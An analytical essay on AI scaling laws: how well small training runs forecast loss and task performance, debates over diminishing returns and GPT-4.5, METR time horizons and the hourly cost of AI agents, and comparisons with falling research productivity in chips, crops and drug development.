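Rescaling an axis can make any rising curve straight. If we define a model's capability as the amount of compute that a fixed method would need to match it, returns to compute under that method are constant by definition. If we use the logarithm of that amount instead, returns diminish, and if we use its square, they increase. All three scales rank the models in the same order. The claims that compute has diminishing returns and that capability is growing exponentially are therefore neither true nor false unless we specify a unit of capability.

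The factor by which compute must grow to get from one result to another does not depend on the scale used to measure those results. In the first table, going from half the benchmark questions to 91% of them takes 100 times the compute. Going from ten-minute tasks to tasks of an hour and 40 minutes also takes 100 times the compute, since these are the same models. Critics can point to that factor whichever measure is used, but to call the gain small they have to say what it is for. Changing the scale doesn't alter savings in compute either, or a complete standstill, such as perfect play in Connect Four, where more compute changes nothing.

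Once someone chooses a unit of capability, how much returns diminish is a factual question. They diminish severely for an engineer who checks short pieces of code. For an engineer who hands over long tasks, an exponent of 0.6 means that ten times the training compute lets the model complete tasks about four times as long. Whether that gain justifies the extra compute depends on what the longer tasks are worth and what it costs to run the model on them.

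## How well scaling laws predict progress

A developer pays for a training run before it knows how good the model will be. Defenders of scaling therefore value the laws for their reliability, because even when returns are poor, a company can know roughly how much improvement its money will buy. As Lu writes, "Returns decline, but they do not become arbitrary." This argument is strong when applied to a model's loss but weaker when applied to its performance on the tasks that customers pay for.

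### Forecasting a large run from small ones

The developer first chooses the model's design, the mix of training text and the rules for adjusting settings as the model grows. It then trains a series of small models this way and fits a curve to their losses, estimating the floor, the exponent and an overall multiplier. Extending the curve forecasts the large run's loss. The invented series below follows the compute-only formula of Gundlach and colleagues. The developer has trained the three smallest models and wants to forecast the loss of the largest.

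| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Fall from previous row | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.914 | | measured |
| 10²⁰ | 2.550 | 0.364 | measured |
| 10²¹ | 2.295 | 0.255 | measured |
| 10²² | 2.116 | 0.179 | forecast |
| 10²³ | 1.991 | 0.125 | forecast |
| 10²⁴ | 1.904 | 0.087 | forecast |
| 10²⁵ | 1.843 | 0.061 | forecast |

The second measured fall in loss is 70% of the first. If reducible loss follows a power law, each later fall is also 70% of the one before, so the developer can fill in the remaining rows. The three test runs together use about 0.01% of the final run's compute.

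Small errors grow quickly, though. If chance raised the third loss by just 0.01, to 2.305, the same arithmetic would forecast 1.904 for the largest model, the loss the true curve gives for a tenth of the compute. Developers can guard against this by training more sizes, repeating runs with different random starting values, and checking the curve against sizes they left out of the fit. According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), an error in the exponent matters more the further the curve extends, and a change in the data or the training procedure can change the curve itself. A more flexible formula doesn't necessarily predict better. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) compares formulas with two, three and five constants on a public family of models. The formulas with more constants fit the small models better, but the error in predicting larger models fell with three constants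 and rose sharply with five.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known scaling-law forecast. OpenAI couldn't tune GPT-4 by trial and error at full size, so it built training software that behaved predictably across sizes. It fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. By Ord's figures, that is at most half the compute used to train GPT-2. Soon after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI reports that the prediction was highly accurate but gives no figure for the error.

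*delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a model page from the open research project Marin, reports that a forecast recorded in advance came within 0.2% of the loss of the largest model in the Delphi series. The forecast used 1/300 as much compute as the run itself. The 0.2% figure makes the forecast look more accurate than it was, because most of the loss at that size is the floor, which more compute can't lower. By the formula behind the table, 300 times the compute should lower the loss by about 0.41, and 0.2% of the total loss is 0.004. The forecast therefore missed by about 1% of the improvement it was predicting, which is still very accurate.

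### From loss to useful tasks

OpenAI also forecast how GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. The method worked only for problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in many attempts, so it could not forecast when a model would first solve a problem that all the smaller ones had failed.

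Performance on other tasks is much less predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results on 46 tasks. On 18 of them (39%), scores followed a simple function of loss closely enough to extrapolate. On the other 28, as loss fell, scores either fell, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

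Results also depended on the experimental setup. Scores on one test of common sense rose and fell in one research group's experiments but improved smoothly in another's. In one comparison of two training datasets, the dataset that looked better changed when loss was measured on computer code instead of web text.

The 39% figure probably understates how much progress is predictable. Lourie and colleagues count a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular, although benchmark scores usually follow S-curves when compute varies over a wide enough range. They also found that one task that seemed to have no trend showed one when the models covered a wider range of losses. But their result is still a good reason not to assume that a forecast of loss is also a forecast of a particular skill.

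Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probability that models give to wrong answers, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 5% and the most tempting wrong answer 4%, while a larger model gives them 20% and 25%. The larger model picks the wrong answer, even though it gives the right one four times the probability that the small model did.

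Averages over many tasks are easier to forecast because some of the errors cancel. If forecasts for 17 tasks have independent errors of about 5 points each, their average will be off by about 1.2 points. Chen and colleagues fitted separate curves for 17 tasks and combined them to forecast a larger model's score on a broader benchmark. They predicted 0.384, and the model scored 0.387.

Recent work has also improved forecasts for single tasks. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) fitted the logarithm of benchmark accuracy directly to compute with a power law, much as OpenAI had done for HumanEval. This extrapolated better than forecasting loss and then converting it to accuracy, because the errors of the two steps compound. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network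 that learns from the training histories of public models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-curve.

Neither method does much for a task on which every small model scores zero. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, deal with this by making the test easier. They show the model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of each token, and measure how its score rises with the amount of help. More help turned out to act much like more compute, so they fitted both in one S-curve. In its simplest form the score is

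1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*β*₁*C* + *β*₂*H* + *β*₃)))

where *C* is the logarithm of compute, *H* is the amount of help, and the *β*s are fitted constants. The small models' scores with help determine the curve, and setting *H* to zero then gives a forecast for a large model working alone.

They tested this on the largest Delphi model, which used 10²³ FLOP and solved 25.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. They predicted that score to within 3 points using only models with at most 10²⁰ FLOP. An ordinary curve predicted a score 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when it included models with up to 10²² FLOP. Across several model families and three benchmarks, their method reduced the typical error from 21 points to 4.3. However, the models being forecast already existed, and the main comparisons leave out benchmarks on which even the smallest models scored above zero, which give an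 ordinary curve more useful data. The method also needs problems with known solutions, or a stronger model to give the help.

### Three meanings of "diminishing returns"

In November 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, had fallen short of the company's desired performance, and that three leading developers were seeing diminishing returns. The economist Scott Sumner discussed the report in Econlib's *The Importance of Diminishing Returns*, comparing a model to someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks and then reads a hundred more. Sumner argued that this person surely wouldn't end up knowing even twice as much.

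The writer Gwern replied in the comments that everyone in the field already knew this. Developers had measured how fast returns diminish and used the curves to design their models. "The returns have always diminished, right from the start," Gwern wrote. A model that did worse than the curve predicted would be news, and in the short note *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, Gwern argues that "diminishing returns" should refer to that kind of shortfall.

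"Diminishing returns" can mean that the curve flattens, that a model falls below the curve, or that the gain is no longer worth the money spent on it. Gwern's usage, which covers only the second case, has the merit of picking out the only one that would be evidence against the scaling laws. But a company's models can stay on the curve while the company loses money, so this narrow definition leaves out much of what worries critics.

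### GPT-4.5 as a test

In February 2025, OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. Many people were disappointed, and the three meanings help distinguish their reasons.

The curve did flatten. The formula behind the table predicts that loss should fall by about 0.12 from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by about 0.04 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, so anyone who expected another leap like GPT-4 expected more than the scaling law predicted. The second step is smaller partly because compute increased tenfold instead of 70-fold. According to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's staff said in a discussion of the project that they reserved a whole new number for a hundredfold increase.

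There is no good evidence that GPT-4.5 fell below the curve. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, that "we are seeing the same returns" and that the model matched projections from earlier models. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, checked this from outside OpenAI by fitting benchmark scores to compute for eight of Meta's Llama 3 models. GPT-4.5 was on or above that trend, and allowing for two years of better methods gave a similar result. This is suggestive, but it relies on another company's models and a guess about how fast methods improved. OpenAI did not publish its forecast for GPT-4.5. Marin did publish a forecast for a model it trained in 2026, predicting a loss of 2.252, and Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reported that the model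 achieved a lower loss.

Bloomberg and Chen can both be right, since a model can match its forecast loss and still be worse at coding than managers hoped. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) gives these scores for GPT-4.5, GPT-4o (OpenAI's standard model at the time) and o3-mini (a small reasoning model).

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
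| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| General knowledge in many languages (MMMLU) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the type of question, a lead of about 50 to 90 Elo points. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who found that "Everything is a little bit better" but that the gains were hard to point to. Karpathy recalled having the same trouble when comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. In his own informal poll, voters preferred GPT-4o in four of five rounds.

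The clearest argument against GPT-4.5 is its price. Willison notes that OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. At launch, OpenAI described the model as "not a replacement for GPT‑4o" and was unsure whether to keep offering it to developers. About six weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop.

A tenfold increase in pretraining still improved a model, but there were cheaper ways to improve it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new post-training methods cut the pretraining needed for a given performance by roughly a factor of ten. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training match $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training. OpenAI therefore focused on a smaller model, GPT-5, which outperformed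 GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks.

In *Hot take*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of scaling, complained that after half a trillion dollars the industry still had no viable business model. His complaint is about profitability, so the scaling laws could be exactly right even if he is too.

### What predictable returns are worth

An investor might value predictability more than Ord's verdict of "poor but predictable scaling" suggests. Suppose a company has to stake all its money on one training run at a time. One method reliably turns each dollar into $1.30. Another returns $3 per dollar half the time and nothing otherwise, for a higher average of $1.50. After five runs, the reliable method has multiplied the company's money by 3.7. With the gamble, the company has a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five runs and is otherwise bankrupt. Someone with small stakes in hundreds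 of companies could reasonably prefer the gamble, but a developer whose next run costs several times as much as its last can't spread its risk that way.

The example assumes that the company knows its return in dollars, but a scaling law forecasts only loss and, with less certainty, benchmark scores. In the essay for Forethought, Ord adds that early backers of scaling, such as Amodei, also thought the possible benefits vast enough to justify spending thousands of times more. Scaling laws supported their technical expectations, but small training runs couldn't test their judgement of what better AI would be worth. Predictability therefore removes much of the risk that an expensive run will fail technically, though customers may still not pay enough for the result.

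Scaling laws also don't predict how much compute will be available. If the original Chinchilla exponent is exactly right, reducible loss falls by 53% over three years when compute grows fivefold a year, but by only 17% when compute grows by 50% a year. Lu illustrates this with a developer whose yearly supply of hardware and power never grows. After ten years, Lu's formula gives 11 times the starting compute if efficiency stays the same, and about 350 times if efficiency doubles every 16 months. Predicting AI progress by a certain date therefore requires forecasts of spending and efficiency as well as a scaling law.

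Predicting progress from scaling laws also requires a forecast of how much data will be available. In the discussion that Lockwood quotes, OpenAI's staff said compute had been the main limit up to GPT-4, but data had become the limit in some respects with GPT-4.5. Extrapolating from small models to a large one assumes that the large one will have enough text of similar quality. Small runs can't reveal a shortage because they use too little text to run into one.

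## Whether AI agents cost more per hour of work as they improve

An AI *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, running programs and reading the results as it goes. Agents have improved much faster on METR's time horizon than most benchmark scores suggest. But the time horizon only measures whether an agent can do a task, not how much it costs to run. If spending has grown faster than the horizon, part of the progress comes from higher spending, and agents may cost more than people on the longest tasks.

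### How METR measures a time horizon

METR wanted a single scale for comparing models released years apart, because an individual benchmark is useful for only a short time, as METR's David Rein explains in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The scale is human working time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. For most tasks METR pays skilled people to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. Each agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits an S-curve to its successes:

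*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *k* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which *p* is one half.

The agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies between tasks at the horizon, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

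*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also found that the length of tasks that frontier models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

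The growth rate of the time horizon is more reliable than its estimated length. In the previous version of its test, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, with a central estimate of about 12 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler adjusted the human times in several ways. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

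The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans is also harder for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) finds in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI models, so moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

METR deliberately leaves cost out of its headline figures. It wants to measure the best performance a model can reach, so it lets agents keep using tokens until more no longer help, and sometimes far beyond that point. The total cost of running a model in these tests is therefore a poor guide to how much it cost to reach its time horizon.

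### Ord's estimate of the hourly cost

METR gave Ord that explanation when he asked for its cost data. He had good reason to ask. According to his *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), models had grown about 4,000-fold in parameters over seven years, and agents had come to generate about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Together these could raise the computation per task as much as 400-million-fold, while time horizons grew only a few thousandfold, from a few seconds to a few hours. Lower computing prices offset some of the difference, but Ord found that hardly anyone was asking how much.

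Ord's *hourly cost* is the cost of a task at the model's 50% horizon divided by the length of that horizon. If horizons and costs both triple in a year, the hourly cost stays the same. To estimate it, Ord used a chart that METR had published with its results for GPT-5, which shows the horizon each agent reaches as its spending limit rises. With *B* for the limit on each task and *H*(*B*) for the horizon reached under that limit,

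hourly cost = *B* / *H*(*B*)

The *sweet spot* is the limit at which this ratio is lowest. On a chart with two logarithmic axes, the agent's curve has a slope of 1 there, so 1% more money extends the horizon by 1%. Diminishing marginal returns begin slightly before this point, because marginal cost starts to rise while average cost is still falling, although Ord describes the sweet spot as the point where they begin. The *saturation point* comes later, where the slope has dropped to a tenth, a threshold Ord admits is somewhat arbitrary. At that point, a 1% longer horizon takes about 10% more money. If the slope stayed there, doubling the horizon would take 1,024 times the money.

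| Worker | Point on the curve | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Human engineer | cheapest rate | $120 |

Multiplying hourly cost by horizon length gives GPT-5 a spending limit of about $10 per task for a 45-minute horizon and $240 for a 2-hour one, so a horizon 2.7 times as long required 24 times the spending. Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. He took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He expected practical use of agents to fall further and further behind METR's trend, which on this view shows what agents can do when cost hardly matters.

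The evidence is thin, as Ord acknowledges. The chart covered only a few models, and Ord did not fit a trend line or plot hourly cost against release date. METR had also estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those of the expensive o1, and Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower. In a later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars, models with longer time horizons still tend to use more tokens, but the gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others is smaller.

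### Costs measured task by task

One reader of Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggested checking whether inference costs double faster than horizons do. A detailed reply to Ord, posted on LessWrong in 2026, makes a similar comparison using METR's records of individual runs. It multiplies the number of tokens in each run by the model's list price, then divides by the human cost of the same task. The result is the *cost ratio*, which is 1 when the agent costs as much as a person.

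The analysis covered tasks that each model had solved and whose length was within about 25% of that model's 50% horizon. Current frontier models solved these tasks at a median of roughly 3% of the human cost. This ratio did not trend upward across successive models, even as their horizons grew from minutes to hours.

The author then calculated how fast horizons would have grown if agents had to solve each task for less than a set fraction of the human cost. If an agent solves 60% of tasks of some length, and 85% of those solutions are cheap enough, it meets both conditions 51% of the time, so that length is just within its affordable horizon. The affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both without a cap and with caps of a quarter, an eighth and a thirty-second of the human cost. Doubling every 3.0 months multiplies the horizon by 16 in a year, while doubling every 3.3 months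 multiplies it by 12. The tightest caps exclude some models, which leaves fewer points for estimating a trend.

Both sides use METR's data, so most of the disagreement comes from the division in Ord's formula. Suppose an agent always spends $1 for each hour a task would take a person, and succeeds on half of two-hour tasks and some four- and eight-hour tasks. Under a limit of $2 per task, it runs out of money on the longer tasks, which then count as failures in METR's chart, and the fitted horizon falls below two hours. The limit has to rise to $8 before the eight-hour successes count and the horizon returns to two hours. Dividing $8 by two hours gives $4 an hour, four times the agent's actual rate.

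The same thing happens with real models. GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but by Ord's method it needs a spending limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Above $10, most of the further growth in its horizon came from tasks of 4 to 16 hours. According to the reply, Ord in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. The same kind of division gives $5 to $59 an hour with the reply's newer price data, already below an engineer's wage. Those figures are 9 to 64 times the median hourly cost of the tasks the models solved near their horizons. This error varies so much between models that it could create or hide a trend.

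The reply is therefore the better guide to the cost of a typical successful task. Ord's figure is closer to the most a company must be willing to risk on any one task to get a model's full horizon. That limit has risen steeply, which shows that each model eventually reaches a point where more money helps very little. But the rise doesn't show that a new model needs more money than an old one to do an hour's worth of work.

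### Whether agents succeed only on cheap tasks

The reply's main weakness is that it uses the costs of successful runs, which may come from the cheaper tasks of a given length. Tasks of the same length can differ widely in cost, because human effort poorly predicts what an agent spends. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that 11.1% of coding tasks rated at more than an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes.

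In the worst case, every task an agent failed would have cost more to solve than any task it solved. At the 50% horizon, the median success would then be at only the 25th percentile of all tasks by cost, and the typical task could cost far more than 3%. The reply therefore repeats the analysis at the 80% horizon, where the median success could be no lower than the 40th percentile. At that horizon, costs were still below human cost and showed no upward trend, though o1-preview and o1 were notably expensive. This is reassuring, but tasks at a model's 80% horizon are shorter, so their costs don't show what its failed tasks at the 50% horizon would have cost.

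Selection is less of a problem for the trend, because each model fails about half the tasks at its own 50% horizon, so a similar share is excluded every time. Excluding failures would hide a rise in costs only if the failed tasks had become more expensive relative to the solved ones. The author also added the cost of failed runs, which raised the median for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but changed it little for most other models. It is still unknown what those runs would have cost if the agent had continued until it succeeded.

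For an employer, the failures matter more than the tokens. *GDPval* (2025), a test built from professional work, estimates savings for an expert who tries a model, checks the output and does the job personally if the model never gets it right. For one attempt per task,

total cost ÷ human cost = *r* + *v* + (1 − *p*)

where *r* is the cost ratio of an attempt, *v* is the cost of checking it as a share of the human cost, and *p* is the chance of success. With *r* at 3% and *p* at 50%, the total is 53% plus checking. Doubling the token bill raises that to 56%, while raising the success rate to 55% lowers it to 48%. At an 80% success rate and the original token bill, it is 23% plus checking. Retries are cheap and would help, but not on the third of tasks that GPT-5 failed every time.

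The human cost in the ratio is also uncertain. METR's testers lack the background an employee would have, and METR thinks its times are probably too long for people doing similar work in their own jobs. Lewis pointed out that METR's own engineers did some of the tasks about ten times faster. On those tasks, a ratio of 3% would become 30%. If the error is about the same for short and long tasks, it affects the level of the ratio much more than its trend.

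### Cost per task and cost per hour

Ord was right that the total cost of a task at the frontier rises steeply. The total is the ratio of agent cost to human cost, multiplied by the human wage and the length of the task. If the ratio and the wage stay fixed, a task ten times as long costs ten times as much. At 3% of a human wage of $120 an hour, an agent costs $7.20 for a two-hour task and $144 for a 40-hour task, while a person would cost $240 and $4,800. The longer task costs 20 times as much, but the agent still costs 3% of what a person would.

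It is unclear whether the ratio stays at 3% for week-long tasks, since the reply's evidence comes mostly from much shorter ones. AISI compared human working time with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each task, using METR's software tasks and its own cybersecurity tasks. It found a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, but didn't specify which quantity the exponent applies to. With an exponent of 1, tokens grow in proportion to human time and the ratio stays flat, assuming a fixed price per token. If tokens grow as human time to the power 0.7, a task ten times as long takes 5 times the tokens and becomes cheaper relative to a person. If human time instead grows as tokens to the power 0.7, the same task takes 27 times the tokens, and the ratio rises from 3% at two hours to about 11% at 40. AISI's round figures fit this less favourable reading better, because they rise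 faster than human working time. Even then, an agent would cost about a ninth as much as a person, before counting the cost of checking and failures. Falling prices for a given level of performance would reduce that further.

A later METR study gives a less favourable result for agents on open-ended work. In July, METR (2026) proposed the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which people become better value than an agent. The test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took them about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, and called the figure very uncertain.

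Agents started from a record set in March 2026 and could each spend up to $10,000, including the computing costs of their experiments. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Even the best agent was therefore better value than a human only up to a budget of $3,300, which would pay for about 22 hours of human work.

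Ord saw the same flattening in METR's earlier chart, but this measurement also counts the cost of experiments. The flattening is consistent with the low cost of successful runs, because an agent can do some tasks very cheaply and still gain little from extra spending on a problem that keeps getting harder. However, the speedrun is a single problem, and the agents began after people had found most of the easy improvements. The study also left out several newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, and people who use agents for part of the work. METR expects people and agents together to do better than either alone if people choose well when to use the agent, but in some of its earlier studies people did worse with AI than without it.

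## Rising research effort behind steady progress in other technologies

Computer chips improved on schedule for half a century while the industry kept adding researchers, so AI is not the first technology to need fast-growing inputs for steady progress. Both sides of the AI dispute cite this history, defenders because the inputs kept growing for decades and critics because progress depended on that growth. The comparison is more useful if AI's inputs grow at a similar rate and have similar funders.

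### Research productivity in chips, crops and medicine

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from an equation common in economists' models of growth:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

*Research productivity* is the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort behind it. Dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers gives an "effective" number of researchers, which measures that effort.

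Computer chips are a well-known case. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is a continuously compounded growth rate of 35% a year. Maintaining that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year, to an eighteenth of its 1971 level. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over that period, and each doubling took roughly 15% more researchers than the one before.

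The results for crops and for the whole economy, which Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* summarises, follow the same pattern.

| Technology | Progress | Rise in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | steady, 35% a year | 18-fold |
| Yields of major US crops, 1969–2009 | steady, 1.5% a year | 6-fold to 24-fold, depending on the crop |
| Productivity of the US economy since the 1930s | slowing | 20-fold |

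Productivity in the last row means *total factor productivity*, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't account for. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted the years of life gained as fewer people died of a given disease. They found that research productivity fell between 1.2-fold and 25-fold for heart disease and several cancers, according to a critique by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. For the economy as a whole, it fell 41-fold, because research effort rose about 20-fold while growth roughly halved. Bloom and colleagues concluded that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

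### The idea production function

Charles Jones, one of the four economists behind the study, had proposed a formula for this pattern in 1995. It relates the flow of new ideas to the ideas that already exist and the number of people looking for more:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) · *L*^*λ*

Here *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the number of researchers. If *λ* is less than 1, twice as many researchers produce less than twice as many ideas, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* sets how much harder each percentage improvement becomes as technology advances. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology:

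*g*_A = *L*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

If *L* stays constant while *A* rises, growth slows. For growth to stay constant, *L*^*λ* has to grow as fast as *A*^*β*. Raising a quantity to a power multiplies its growth rate by the exponent, so *λ* · *g*_L = *β* · *g*_A, where *g*_L is the growth rate of research effort. Rearranging gives

*g*_A = (*λ*/*β*) · *g*_L

Steady growth in technology therefore requires exponential growth in research, and technology grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as research. The exception is *β* = 0, as in Paul Romer's 1990 model, where a constant number of researchers is enough for steady growth.

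With *λ* set to 1, the figures for chips give *β* = 7/35 = 0.2, so transistor counts grew five times as fast as research effort. For the whole economy, research that doubles every 13 years grows by about 5.3% a year. If that sustains income growth of 2% a year, roughly the long-run American average, *β* is about 2.7, and each doubling of income takes 6.5 times as many researchers as the last. By this measure, chips were unusually easy to improve, even though the 18-fold rise in chip research has become the standard example of ideas getting harder to find.

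The formula also predicts that if research effort stops growing, progress will slow but not stop, because researchers keep adding to what they already know. With *L* constant, *A*^*β* rises by the same amount each year, and the growth rate falls to half its old level after 1/(*λ* · *g*_L) years. For chips that is about 14 years, by which time a doubling would take four years instead of two. After about 29 years it would take six.

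### First-rate discoveries and new drugs

Nicholas Rescher inferred a law of logarithmic returns from the history of science, but it applies only to first-rate discoveries. He thought the number of routine findings grows in proportion to scientists' cumulative effort, while the number of important ones grows more slowly, as a fractional power of that effort. So whether science seems to have diminishing returns depends partly on how important a finding must be to be counted.

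Because Rescher's law concerns cumulative effort, it also implies that discoveries slow gradually once budgets level off. Suppose the total effort ever spent grows 5% a year, doubling every 14 years, and each doubling brings the same number of first-rate discoveries. If annual spending then stops growing, the next doubling takes 20 years, the one after that 40, and the third 80.

In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with the name reversed. The rate of decline, about 7% a year, is almost the same as the one Bloom and colleagues found for chips. But exponentially rising research produced only a steady number of new drugs per decade, whereas in the chip industry it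 produced a steady number of doublings.

Part of the decline reflects tougher requirements for new drugs rather than a shortage of ideas. A new drug has to improve on all the good older ones, many of which are now cheap, and regulators have asked for more evidence after safety failures. The decline also stopped in the 2010s, so Eroom's law was not a fixed trend. Still, drug companies kept raising their research budgets for sixty years while their output per dollar fell about 80-fold. Investors evidently considered the value of each successful drug as well as the number of drugs produced per dollar.

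### The dispute over Bloom and colleagues' measures

Guzey and colleagues object that the fall in research productivity depends on what researchers assume a single idea does. In 2014 the industry was adding transistors to its chips more than a million times faster than in 1971. Research productivity rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, but fell 18-fold if each adds a fixed percentage. Both assumptions fit the same curve, so researchers can't tell from the data which is right. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* similarly questions why percentage growth should be the benchmark.

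Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might have been "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" But Guzey and colleagues point out that Bloom's paper doesn't measure all progress in percentages. It measures gains in life expectancy in years, because life expectancy has risen in a roughly straight line, but it measures gains in crop yields in percentages, although they have risen in a straight line too. If an analyst always picks the unit in which past progress looks steady, measured productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises.

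As with AI benchmarks, though, changing the unit doesn't change how much the input had to grow. Chipmakers needed 18 times the research effort to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip on schedule. Whether that was a poor return depends on what a doubling was worth in 2014, when it added billions of transistors, compared with 1971, when it added a few thousand.

The 18-fold figure is uncertain. It covers all the research at the main chip companies, and it drops to 8-fold when Bloom and colleagues count only the part related to semiconductors. Guzey and colleagues then add three assumptions: half of the remaining research served other products, such as solar cells and sensors; the average researcher became less able as the most talented people moved into software; and older companies became slower at using ideas. Together these would mean that ideas for better chips had become twice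 as easy to find. Guzey and colleagues offer this only to show how much the estimate depends on such assumptions, and think it extremely unlikely that the research needed for a doubling really stayed constant. Even an 8-fold rise over 43 years is growth of about 5% a year.

There is better evidence for the assumption about talent, though it concerns researchers in general. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, while their share of the workforce tripled. On these figures, the share adjusted for ability rose only about 1.5-fold. They infer the decline in ability partly from the fact that researchers who move to other work earn less than those who stay, which suggests that people on the margin of a research career are less able than the average researcher.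 This part of the decline should end when the share stops rising. Allowing for it multiplies the long-run growth rate that Jones's model predicts by 1.85, adding about half a percentage point a year.

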